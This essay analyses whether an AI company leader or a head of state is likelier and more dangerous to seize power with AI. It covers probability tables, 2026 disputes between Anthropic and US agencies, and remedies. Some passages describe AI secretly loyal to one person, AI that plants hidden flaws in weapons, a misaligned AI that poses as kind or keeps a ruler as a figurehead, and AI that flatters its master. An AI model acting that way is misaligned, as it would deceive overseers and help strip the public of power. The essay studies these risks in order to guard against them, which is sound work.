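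Davidson then wondered whether his figure should be higher, since a coup could come from either a company or the executive and he might need to add the two risks. If each route has a 16% chance, adding them gives 32%, but this double-counts the cases in which both would have worked. If the routes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 71%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 29%.

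The two routes probably aren't independent, because both depend on very capable AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes capable enough, and that each route then has a 32% chance of working. Each still has a 16% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%, slightly below the 29% it would be if they were independent. This arithmetic doesn't help rank the two, because it assumes they are equally likely to succeed.

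The AI Futures Project and Davidson estimate the chances of different events. The project's range of 2% to 20% is for a single chief executive becoming dictator, in a discussion of someone effectively ruling the world. The team says the chance is larger if small groups are included. The range has no deadline and assumes that AI doesn't take over. Davidson's 10% is for any AI-enabled coup in one country within thirty years, and it doesn't assume that AI won't take over.

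Multiplying the range by the chance of avoiding AI takeover removes one of these differences. If that chance is 90%, as Davidson thinks, the range of 2% to 20% becomes 1.8% to 18%. If it is 30%, the range becomes 0.6% to 6%. So whoever gave the 20% estimate is probably more worried about chief executives alone than Davidson is about all plotters together, unless that person thinks AI takeover is at least 50% likely. But the team gives no matching estimate for heads of state, so its range doesn't show which kind of leader it considers more dangerous.

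A LessWrong commenter on the AI Futures Project's story thinks subtle political manipulation by a loyal AI would raise the odds of a chief executive becoming world dictator at most tenfold. A 0.1% chance without secret loyalty would rise to only about 1%. To reach the project's range of 2% to 20%, the starting chance would have to be between 0.2% and 2.4%, which seems high for something that has never happened. The commenter has low confidence in the tenfold figure, which doesn't cover other things a secretly loyal AI could do, such as putting hidden flaws in weapons.

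### How the ranking changes with the assumptions

A simple model helps show what the ranking depends on. A chief executive gets an opportunity to seize power if one company gets far ahead of its rivals, which has probability *d*. The president gets one if the armed forces come to rely on machines he can command, which has probability *m*. Suppose each leader would try 40% of the time, given the opportunity. Suppose also that a president who tries succeeds 40% of the time, and a chief executive only 20%, because he has to keep his plan secret.

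The president's overall chance is 0.16 × *m*, and the chief executive's is 0.08 × *d*. If the chief executive also needs to control the army's machines, his chance falls to 0.08 × *d* × *m*. All these inputs are illustrative. In the table's figures for China, the head of state's success rate doubles to 80% and the chief executive's falls to 5%.

| Assumptions | Head of state | Chief executive who doesn't need the army's machines | Chief executive who does |
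|---|---|---|---|
| Close race between companies (*d* = 10%, *m* = 50%) | 8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| One company probably far ahead (*d* = 90%, *m* = 50%) | 8% | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| The same lead, slow military automation (*d* = 90%, *m* = 10%) | 1.6% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| The same lead, fast military automation (*d* = 90%, *m* = 90%) | 14.4% | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| China, one company probably far ahead (*d* = 90%, *m* = 50%) | 16% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

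Davidson argues in the Cognitive Revolution interview that competition between companies reduces the danger from a chief executive but not from the president. Even with a hundred AI companies, he says, a government could still choose to deploy systems loyal to its leader.

The chief executive is more likely than the president to seize power only when the army automates slowly and he can succeed without its machines, for instance by manipulating officials who rely on his AI. In this model, *d* has to be more than twice *m*. Adding Davidson's 2% for politics without AI would raise the president's chance in the third row to 3.6%, still half the chief executive's.

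If the chief executive does need the army's machines, the pace of automation can't make him the greater risk, because it changes both leaders' chances in the same proportion. He would have to succeed more often once he tried, which means that secret control of the army would have to work more reliably than open command of it. With *d* at 90%, his success rate would have to be above 44%, compared with the president's 40%.

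China looks different because an autocrat needs fewer further steps to seize full power. Davidson told AXRP that he considers the risk of an executive coup in countries like China and Russia very large. Chinese company leaders are also less able to defy the state. In November 2020, regulators halted Ant Group's record share sale less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them.

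In the United States in late 2026, the leading companies are close together and the armed forces have only begun to automate. If *d* and *m* were both 10%, the president would have a 1.6% chance of seizing power and the chief executive at most 0.8%. But a company that automates its research early might pull far ahead within months, while an army needs years to buy robots and learn to use them. The danger from a company leader could therefore exceed the danger from a president until the army's robots arrived.

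## How rule by each would differ

Even if a president were twice as likely as an AI company's chief executive to seize power, the chief executive would be the greater danger if his rule would do more than twice as much harm. Some of that harm depends on personal traits such as cruelty, which either leader could have. But the way a leader takes power also affects what he can do with it and how easily others can take it back.

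| Aspect | Head of state | Company leader | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Everyone knows who rules | The public may never know, if he works through loyal AI or a puppet president | Route |
| Speed | Often years of small steps | Long, quiet preparation, then a few days or no obvious moment at all | Route |
| Reversibility | Best early on, while officials can still refuse | Poor, because few people know what to undo | Route |
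| Violence | Probably limited while he wants to look legitimate | Very little with a puppet, a lot if his own drones must beat an army | Route at first, then character |
| Supporters | A party, generals and officials | Perhaps a few employees | Route, until AI replaces them |
| Reach | Depends on the country | Probably worldwide | Mostly the country, then character |
| Permanence | Depends on who builds his next AI | He controls how later AI is made | Route |

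### Open rule and hidden rule

A president who took power by making the army's robots obey him would rule openly, so his opponents would know whom to resist and foreign governments whom to punish. A company leader whose AI steered officials' decisions could rule secretly for years, while voters went on blaming the president for what the government did.

An AI company leader who ruled secretly through officials could only get them to do things they might plausibly have chosen themselves. He could block every bill that threatened his company, but if he started jailing journalists, people would ask who had ordered it. Hidden rule would therefore probably be milder than open dictatorship, at least until he had a loyal army and no longer needed to hide.

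Rule by a company leader whose AI systems were secretly loyal to him would also be harder to undo than rule by a president who had publicly demanded obedient ones. If the president died suddenly, the engineers who maintain the systems would know about the setting, and a successor could have them change it or make the systems obey him instead. If the company leader died suddenly, the engineers might not know the loyalty existed. If they found it, they would have to work out which systems shared it, and the AI they would normally use for that job might be one of them.

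Either leader could take power without killing many people. Davidson told AXRP that coups often happen without bloodshed. But if people resisted a ruler with loyal machines, only the ruler's character would limit the killing.

### How Davidson ranks coups

In a 2025 interview for the Future of Life Institute, Gus Docker asked Davidson what makes one coup worse than another. Davidson began with the number of people who end up in charge. He said rule by one person is the worst. Rule by ten would still be very bad, but ten people would hold a wider range of moral views and would have to argue and compromise. A group is also less likely to be made up of psychopaths than a lone ruler is to be one. Rule by a hundred would be better than rule by ten, but still pretty bad.

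This slightly favours a head of state, who would probably start with a coalition that expected a share of power, though AI could eventually remove his need to share it.

Davidson's next criterion is competence, which he thinks people underrate. A competent ruler would be better at handling a pandemic or de-escalating a war. He expects company leaders to be more competent than heads of state, though some are more dogmatic than others. Any ruler could in principle become competent by taking good advice from AI, but Davidson doubts that all of them would. He guesses that Donald Trump, for example, would not give up tariffs even if a very smart AI told him they were bad for the economy. Trump could also have his AI keep telling him he was right.

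Docker suggested that an overly loyal AI could make its master less competent by agreeing with whatever he had just said. Davidson liked the point and contrasted such an AI with a loyal one that challenges its master for his own good. A president who openly demands obedience seems more likely to end up with an AI that flatters him. A company leader has more reason to want one that can disagree with him, because a secretly loyal AI has to use its own judgement for long periods.

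Competence is only welcome in a ruler whose aims are tolerable, however. An incompetent tyrant makes mistakes that give his opponents a chance.

Davidson's last criterion was the ruler's values. He cared less about which moral theory the ruler believed than about whether the ruler was open-minded. A ruler who imposed his own vision on everyone would be much worse than one who let people with different ideas develop and debate them. Open-mindedness depends almost entirely on character. Davidson didn't say how much weight each criterion should get, so his ranking doesn't settle whether a president or a company leader would be worse.

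Whoever seizes power is unlikely to be typical of either group. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) argues that people vary enormously in how moral they are, and that someone who seizes power is probably self-obsessed, with strong dark-triad traits. Such a person might do terrible things out of sadism or revenge. Davidson also sees some reason for hope, because ruthless people often mistreat others to get something they want. A ruler with total control and vast wealth would have less to gain from mistreating people, and might behave better once he felt secure.

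Stalin had beaten all his serious rivals by 1929, yet his police executed nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938. He may have felt much less secure than he was, and loyal machines wouldn't necessarily make a ruler like him feel safer.

### How a takeover could become worldwide

Some experts believe that the first country to develop superintelligence could disable its rivals' weapons, perhaps including their nuclear weapons, with little loss to itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls this the dominance doctrine. It adds that whoever controlled the AI might seize the winning country in a "snap coup" and would then dominate the world as well. The paper also describes experts who expect AI to replace a lot of human work without letting one country prevail over the rest.

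A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that countries growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots could do all work, an economy could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and its growth would speed up as it got bigger. Forethought models output as *Y₀* / (1 − *kY₀t*), where *Y₀* is the starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. Under this formula the growth rate is always *k* times current output, so an economy twice as big as another grows at twice the rate.

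Suppose one country has 60% of world output and initially grows at 3.3% a year, while the rest of the world has 40% and initially grows at 2.2%. Suppose also that each side's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, and that the two sides neither trade nor copy each other. The country would then have 80% of world output after 25 years and 94% after 29. The formula gives it infinite output after 30 years, so the formula must stop holding before then.

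The country must start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 73% of the world total. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

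Other countries could also keep up by copying. American companies would compete to sell them AI, and most of the factories and workers that the AI would direct are outside the United States. If American AI helped a German factory build better robots, the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that make Americans richer. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power might be able to impose such a ban, since obedient AI would run both the government and much of the economy.

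A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks copying by rivals would be less of an obstacle. Once AI does the research, no human employees know the secrets, so there is nobody to bribe or recruit as a spy. By this reasoning, even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a big enough head start in AI and nobody attacked or embargoed it.

### Does divided power at home protect foreigners?

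Davidson thinks the United States is unlikely to take all economic and strategic power for its own citizens if there is no coup. He told AXRP that some powerful Americans believe in democracy and trade, or like particular countries such as Britain, and that American AI companies would compete for foreign customers, which would keep prices down. A dictator could order every company to charge foreigners the most they could pay, and could ignore their other interests. Daniel Filan added that someone who stages a coup is probably more aggressive than most people.

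The argument is reasonable, but divided power has often failed to protect foreigners. Britain had rival parties and competing firms throughout the nineteenth century, and by 1913 it ruled almost a quarter of the world's people, who had little say in which party won. Divided power seems to help foreigners mainly when some of the groups sharing it like them or profit from dealing with them. Divided power would therefore protect Britain today much better than China. Forethought thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing limits on chip exports, which would not require a coup.

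A president who seized power would have an army, alliances and nuclear weapons. A company leader might spread his rule abroad more quietly, because foreign governments may already be using his AI. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Davidson imagined the United States selling India AI that was secretly loyal to American interests, or giving one Indian politician exclusive access to superintelligence. A company leader could try the same for himself. If only his company had frontier AI, he would already face no competition to keep prices down for foreign buyers.

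Forethought also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world without first taking over a state, and finds it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The world's machines, buildings and other productive capital are worth roughly $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought had estimated elsewhere that doubling would take about a year soon after AI matched people at all work. At that rate, the company would need nearly nine years, giving a government plenty of time to step in. Forethought now thinks faster doubling is more likely than it first did, because the company's AI would probably be far beyond human level by then.

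### A takeover in a weaker state

A seizure of power in a small country could be just as bad for its people as one in the United States would be for Americans. Davidson told AXRP that past coups mostly happened in countries that were already badly governed, so people there had less to lose than Americans would. But that difference matters little if nobody can ever remove the new ruler.

Davidson thinks a weaker country matters much less for the long-term future, because its dictator will probably get almost none of the resources of space once the United States and China have taken them. He called this a brutal way to count, and also gave the humanitarian view that such a takeover is a tragedy for the people under it. He warned that a weak dictator might make his rule permanent through a deal with a stronger country. Refusing to sell AI to autocracies might only delay this, since China could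 eventually supply them.

Frontier AI companies are nearly all in the countries that lead in AI, whereas heads of state govern almost 200 countries, most of which are far behind. So a typical seizure of power by a company leader would affect the rest of the world much more than a typical one by a head of state. The American and Chinese heads of state are exceptions, since a seizure by either could reach just as far.

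### How long it could last

Dictators have usually lost power by dying, losing a war or being overthrown by people they relied on. AI soldiers would make revolt and betrayal much less likely. A ruler would still die, but he could tell his machines to obey an heir or keep enforcing his laws. Even without AI, the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948.

A company leader may find it easier to keep his AI systems loyal to him, because he controls how later ones are made. A president has to trust whoever supplies his upgrades, unless he takes over the supplier.

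Some researchers think AI-backed rule could last far longer than any family. New inventions have often upset the balance of power, but Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that this would stop once there were no more major technologies to invent. AI would also help rulers predict events much better, so they would make fewer of the mistakes that lose them power. If defenders of a star system could always beat attackers, nobody from outside could remove whoever held it. A temporary lead could also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so the first country to capture much of the rest would be very hard to catch.

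These ideas are speculative. *Weak point in “most important century”*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, defends the view that this century could set the course of societies for billions of years, but lists it as one of the weakest points in the "most important century" case and calls the writer's own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Fifty years of rule by someone who can't be removed is much easier to believe. The machines would only have to keep working and obeying the ruler, and the ruler would have to avoid losing a war. Davidson described a future in which the United States avoids a coup but China's leader uses AI to secure his rule a few years later. The two countries might then compete or make a deal, and China might remain a dictatorship indefinitely.

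### Surviving institutions and cosmopolitan aims

People might fear a head of state less because he would probably keep the legislature, courts and elections, if only for show, and someone might later make them work again. In Spain, for example, the parliament Francisco Franco had created voted in November 1976, a year after his death, to replace itself with an elected one.

Franco's parliament voted for democratic reform only after he was dead and the new king wanted change. The emperor Augustus kept Rome's Senate and consuls, but the Republic never came back. If AI systems that obeyed the ruler did the work of the courts and ministries, a reformer would have even less to revive. A company leader ruling through a puppet president would also keep the institutions, probably with fewer changes than a president who seized power would make.

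A company leader might care more than a president about people abroad. His staff and customers come from many countries, and OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, whereas a president promises to serve one nation. The public couldn't dismiss either leader once he had seized power, but voters have usually seen something of a president's record and chosen him at least once, while nobody elected the company leader.

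A nationalist might be content with ruling his own country, but a ruler who wants to help all of humanity may also conclude that he needs to govern all of it. Foreigners would have no way to hold him to his promises. Davidson's test of whether a ruler would let other people pursue their own ideas seems a better guide than how many people he says he wants to help.

### When the real ruler is an AI

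Either leader could be used by a misaligned AI, which might let his coup succeed and then replace him. A company leader has fewer people to help him watch for this than a head of state does, because he has to keep his plan secret.

If an AI seizes a country for a leader and then lets him rule it, that is some evidence that the AI is loyal, since it could have kept the country for itself. But a misaligned AI might keep him as a figurehead for a while, for instance because foreign governments would rather deal with a person. In that case, it would hardly matter whether he had been a president or a chief executive.

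In a note he labels as rough, Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He argues that developers reward AI for being kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness in people. He also argues that an AI is less likely to be vengeful, and that any AI able to take over would be too clever to make many disastrous mistakes.

The main difficulty, which Davidson acknowledges, is that we know much less about what future AI will value than about what people value, so even if AI is better on average, the worst AI could be much worse than the worst person. An AI that has seized power is also one whose training has failed. Davidson answers that the training may have failed only at making the AI obedient, and that the AI could still have fairly good values. He is less confident about future systems, which may spend most of their training on automated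 tasks that reward getting things done.

A LessWrong commenter replied to Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* that people on the site had considered the question before and concluded that human rule was probably better on average than AI rule. Davidson's argument rests partly on how kind the AI models of early 2025 seemed, but a model hiding its aims would also have seemed kind.

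## When companies and governments check each other, and when they combine

The simplest way to restrain the head of an AI company is to give the government authority over the company. Officials could inspect its models, delay a dangerous release or take it over. But those officials work for a head of state, and if he wants to seize power, they could get him the best AI before anyone else. An independent company can avoid this danger by refusing to build AI soldiers that obey one man. But it can also keep its strongest models to itself, and then nobody can make its leader share them.

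### Moving the risk without reducing it

Rose Hadshar, who helped write Forethought's report on coups, warned in an interview with 80,000 Hours that some measures may reduce one actor's chance of seizing power only by raising another's. One of her examples is auditing AI models for secret loyalties. A well-meaning company might secretly build its models so that it could switch them off if a president used them to seize power. A good audit would expose this, and the company could no longer stop him. Government oversight of AI companies has the same drawback, because it makes a company coup harder but gives officials more power to abuse.

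A secret switch is a poor safeguard because outsiders can't tell a well-meaning company from one that wants the switch for itself. The company could disclose the switch and give a court the key. Oversight is harder to fix, because much depends on whom the overseers work for.

Suppose a company leader has a 6% chance of seizing power and the president has a 4% chance. Inspectors who report only to the president cut the company leader's chance to 3%, but they also give the president access to the company's unreleased models, which raises his chance to 7%. The total is still 10%. If the inspectors also report to the legislature and can't pass the models to anyone, the president's chance might stay at 4%, and the total would fall to 7%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a measure can restrain the person it targets without reducing the total risk.

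An interviewer asked Hadshar whether we should trust companies or governments if we had to choose, and she had no robust answer. Some people would rather have Google than the American government as dictator of the world because they expect Google to be more competent. Others prefer the government because it represents people and faces stronger checks.

Two American disputes in 2026 each set a company against a government. There is no evidence that anyone involved was trying to seize power, but the disputes show how much each side can do to the other.

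### Anthropic and the Defense Department

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the department used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

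In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The company argued in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. Both restrictions matter here because a president who wanted to seize power would need to watch his opponents and have weapons that don't depend on soldiers.

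On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were understandable, but that the department had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave them until 5 pm on 27 February to drop the limits. If they refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without them. They refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March he designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

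Hegseth argued that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses. The more practical argument is that commanders can't base plans on a tool that might refuse in the middle of an operation. A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic's leaders had once said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A veto of that kind would also help a company leader who was planning a coup.

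On the other side, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that his exceptions concerned only two broad areas of use. He had also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. Refusing to provide a tool for watching citizens doesn't give a company the power to watch them. "Lawful" is also a weak standard if legislators wrote the law before AI could read everyone's messages, or if a president has captured the courts that interpret it. As machines replace soldiers who might have disobeyed, suppliers become some of the few left who can refuse to take part.

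The case for letting companies refuse the government seems stronger as long as the government can buy elsewhere, because then a company decides only what its own staff and models do. If only one company had AI good enough for modern war, its leader would decide, based on personal conscience, what the country's army could do, and the case for giving elected officials the final say would be much stronger.

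In this dispute the government could buy from another company, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. One company's refusal therefore does little to restrain a president unless its rivals refuse too. Hadshar lists a lack of coordination between AI companies among the things that would have to go wrong for a head of state to get an army loyal to him.

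### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The day after the date on the formal designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei about a contract and said "we are very close here". Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

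On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under the other law, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. The majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

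Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority pointed to Claude's refusal to help some researchers at one agency and to Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. The evidence looks weaker in Judge Lin's account, in which the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department, before it acted, that he did not object to the operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

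On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it. Meanwhile, the Department of War can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

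The appeals ruling makes one of the main proposals for preventing coups harder to carry out. Forethought recommends that companies write limits into government contracts, and points out that a leader can't remove technically enforced limits on his own. Anthropic's limits were only contractual, so nothing physically stopped the department from ignoring them. But the department may be able to exclude a company for training its limits into the model. A supplier whose military AI refused to help with a coup could then lose its contracts to one whose AI wouldn't refuse. A department could still ask for such refusals, but the danger comes from one that wouldn't. Congress could remove this problem by requiring the same refusals from every supplier.

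The government's fear of its suppliers is reasonable. A company doesn't need access to a deployed model to influence it if it has already trained a loyalty into it. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the risk is a reason to test every supplier's AI, including models from companies that accept all lawful uses. Excluding one company also leaves the department with fewer models to compare.

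### The models withdrawn in June

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic employees, from using the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The company couldn't separate out foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for all customers.

Officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that public information about the models gave some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence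 might use them, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that using software remotely isn't an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access.

The department had not made the order public, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

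On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its newest models only to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future model releases.

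This is partly reassuring for anyone worried about company leaders, because a government took a leading company's best products off the market in one evening, and the company obeyed even though it said the government was wrong. But the letter didn't stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models. A company leader who was plotting to seize power could have kept using his best AI after the public, and anyone who might have used it against him, had lost access. Restricting releases can make a company leader's access more exclusive, so a government that fears him also has to look at what happens inside the company.

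The case is more worrying as a precedent for heads of state. One cabinet member cut off access to the models with an unpublished letter, and another letter determined who regained access to one of them. A president could use the same procedure to give his allies the best AI and keep it from newspapers, opposition parties or the legislature. That doesn't seem to have happened in June, when the first American organisations to regain access ran or defended critical infrastructure, but nothing in the procedure would have prevented it.

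Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. That process could be too slow when hackers are already exploiting a flaw. One compromise is an emergency order that expires after two weeks unless a court extends it. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under that rule a judge would have had to see the evidence. The law could also require any exemption to apply to everyone who meets a published standard, so that the government could stop a release without choosing the customers.

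### One national project

A centralised project would put frontier AI in a single programme, ending the contest between companies and government. Forethought advises governments to avoid this unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to make any such project coup-proof. A single project has no competitors to check its systems. Whoever runs it has exclusive access by default and the technical control of a company leader, and may also have some of the state's authority, a combination Dr. Reeves had in Forethought's story.

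Hadshar thinks an AI version of the Manhattan Project would probably be bad, especially if it involved only the United States and one company. She is also wary of international projects, even though they sound fairer. She worries that so much would depend on one new institution that its founders would have to design it almost perfectly, for conditions nobody has experienced.

Davidson allows that a well-designed public project could lower the risk. This is most plausible if one company would otherwise have pulled far ahead, because merging the others into it would then sacrifice little competition. A public project could also have checks that no private company has now, such as directors chosen by different parties and auditors whom its head can't dismiss. Without rivals close behind, it would have less reason to skip tests. But it looks much worse than having four or five well-matched companies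 under decent supervision.

The project would need most of what Forethought recommends for companies, but in a stricter form. Independent auditors would have to see the training data and code as well as the finished models. Security rules would have to bind the project's own leaders. The legislature would need regular reports on what the AI could do and how the project was using its computers. Several independent bodies would need access to the AI, or nobody outside the project would be able to check it. No one person should be able to both appoint the project's head and replace the auditors.

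Hadshar and her colleague Will MacAskill prefer a model based on Intelsat, the organisation that managed the global satellite network. An international body would govern how AI is developed and used, but would contract the work out to several companies with similar abilities. This would keep some competition under common rules. Hadshar admits it would fail if AI began improving itself so fast that one contractor left the rest behind.

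Governments are most likely to centralise AI during a war or a panic, when they are also most likely to drop safeguards that slow them down. The decision would be hard to undo. A later government could make competition legal again, but real competitors would take much longer to return, because the other companies would have handed over their computers and lost their best researchers. So it makes sense to ask for strong evidence that a centralised project is necessary before starting one, and to agree on its safeguards before the need arises.

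### When the two leaders are allies

A company and a government can restrain each other only if they disagree. If a president and a company leader plan to seize power together, each supplies what the other lacks. The president can command the army, block investigations and pardon people for federal crimes. The company leader has the best AI and people who know how to train it. The company leader no longer has to fool the government's auditors, because they work for the president, who can now count on the company not to refuse to supply the AI.

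An alliance between an AI company and a head of state could grow out of ordinary business. The company wants contracts and gentle regulation, and a president wants AI that does whatever he asks. If the government rewards suppliers that agree to this and punishes those that refuse, it will end up with compliant suppliers, even if nobody planned that. Hadshar worries that outsiders will struggle to tell normal corruption and collusion from a deal that would permanently take away their power. Such a deal might also make enough money to buy off other business leaders who could have objected.

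The American government and its AI companies were not allies of this kind in 2026. They were fighting in public and in court, and the Commerce Department's terms for lifting its controls concerned security. But a private promise to work together on all future models could become something worse under other leaders, so the legislature should be able to read such agreements in full.

A president and a company leader who allied to seize power would have good reason to distrust each other. The president could not be sure whether his new army obeyed him or the company leader, and the company leader would have to expect the president to take the company once that leader was no longer useful. The East India Company, for example, replaced Mir Jafar three years after putting him on the throne of Bengal. This distrust might lead one of them to back out or warn the public. But it might instead lead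 one to remove the other after they had disabled the courts together, which would not protect anyone else.

The only useful checks on an alliance between a company and a government are people and institutions that neither leader can dismiss or replace. These include legislators, judges, state governments, rival companies and journalists, and they will need their own AI to keep up.

### What each remedy would restrain

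| Remedy | Company leader | Head of state | The two as allies | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model specification that bars help with a seizure | Yes, if he can't change or bypass it | Yes, if it covers government models | Hardly, since they can agree to drop it | Somebody has to define "illegitimate" |
| AI that follows the law | Partly, because much of his preparation may be legal | Yes, until he controls the law | Partly | Machines would have to judge orders |
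| Several suppliers for military AI | Yes | No, if they all sell him obedient systems | A little, if rivals can inspect the systems | Expense, and systems that work badly together |
| Outside audits | Yes | Only if the auditors don't work for him | Only if they work for neither | Leaked secrets, and loyalties that tests miss |
| Strong AI for legislatures and courts | Yes | Yes | Yes | More people who could misuse or leak it |
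| Joint authorisation of autonomous weapons | Not if the weapons are secretly loyal to him | Yes, if he doesn't choose who signs | Hardly | Delay in an emergency |

The January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's specification for how its model should behave, flatly forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. The reasoning is that such seizures have always needed many people's help, so an AI that replaces those people should be as able to refuse as they were. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, is still accountable to courts, elections or a free press, and is acting openly.

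The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec was less direct. In it, OpenAI committed not to let its models be used for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding people's participation in civic life, and told the models to follow the law. These rules would prohibit much of what someone plotting to seize power would need, but a company leader might quietly gather influence without breaking any of them.

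A company that writes a specification for how its AI behaves can also rewrite it. Anthropic's specification covers its general-access models, but the company also has specialised models that don't fully fit it. An army is likely to buy a specialised model, so the specification's rules could be missing where people most need them. Someone plotting to seize power could also split the plan into hundreds of small tasks that each look harmless to the AI doing them.

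Another difficulty is that Anthropic's rule tells Claude to refuse illegitimate orders, but not to stop others from carrying them out. If a loyal tenth of an automated army took the capital, as in Davidson's example, the coup would succeed even if the rest refused every illegitimate order. Yet AI that used force whenever it thought it saw a coup would also be dangerous, especially if it was mistaken or misaligned. A safer rule might let military AI defend named institutions, but only when several authorities outside the executive asked it to.

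### AI that follows the law

Cullen O'Keefe and others at the Institute for Law & AI have proposed training AI systems to obey the law even when their users want otherwise. Hadshar calls this a robust policy for government AI. It would help against a head of state, who usually needs somebody to carry out unlawful orders. It is less useful against a company leader, who may be able to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system without committing a crime.

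The Anthropic dispute shows a limit of this remedy, because a model constrained only by the law would have helped with any legal surveillance, which is roughly what the Defense Department was asking for. The remedy also gets weaker as a leader gains control of the legislature and the courts, since he can make his next step legal before he takes it. The AI could still slow him down by making him change the law in public first.

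Rules for buying AI would make this remedy much more practical. If each company decides for itself how its military AI should treat unlawful orders, the most compliant company has an advantage in winning contracts. With one rule for all suppliers, none loses a contract by following it. The complaint about unelected executives also largely disappears, because an elected legislature has made the choice. Without such a rule, a government could buy loyal systems from every supplier, as Hadshar points out.

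### Access for legislatures and courts

Giving legislatures and courts strong AI of their own is one of the few remedies that should restrain both company leaders and heads of state. A congressional committee could use it to search a military contract for hidden chains of command, or to check a company's account of its safety tests. Hadshar would also like investigative journalists to have the best models.

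In August 2025, Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to offer Claude to all three branches. After Trump's order in February, the agency suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. A legislature that gets its AI through the executive could lose it whenever the two are in conflict, so it needs its own contracts and preferably its own computers.

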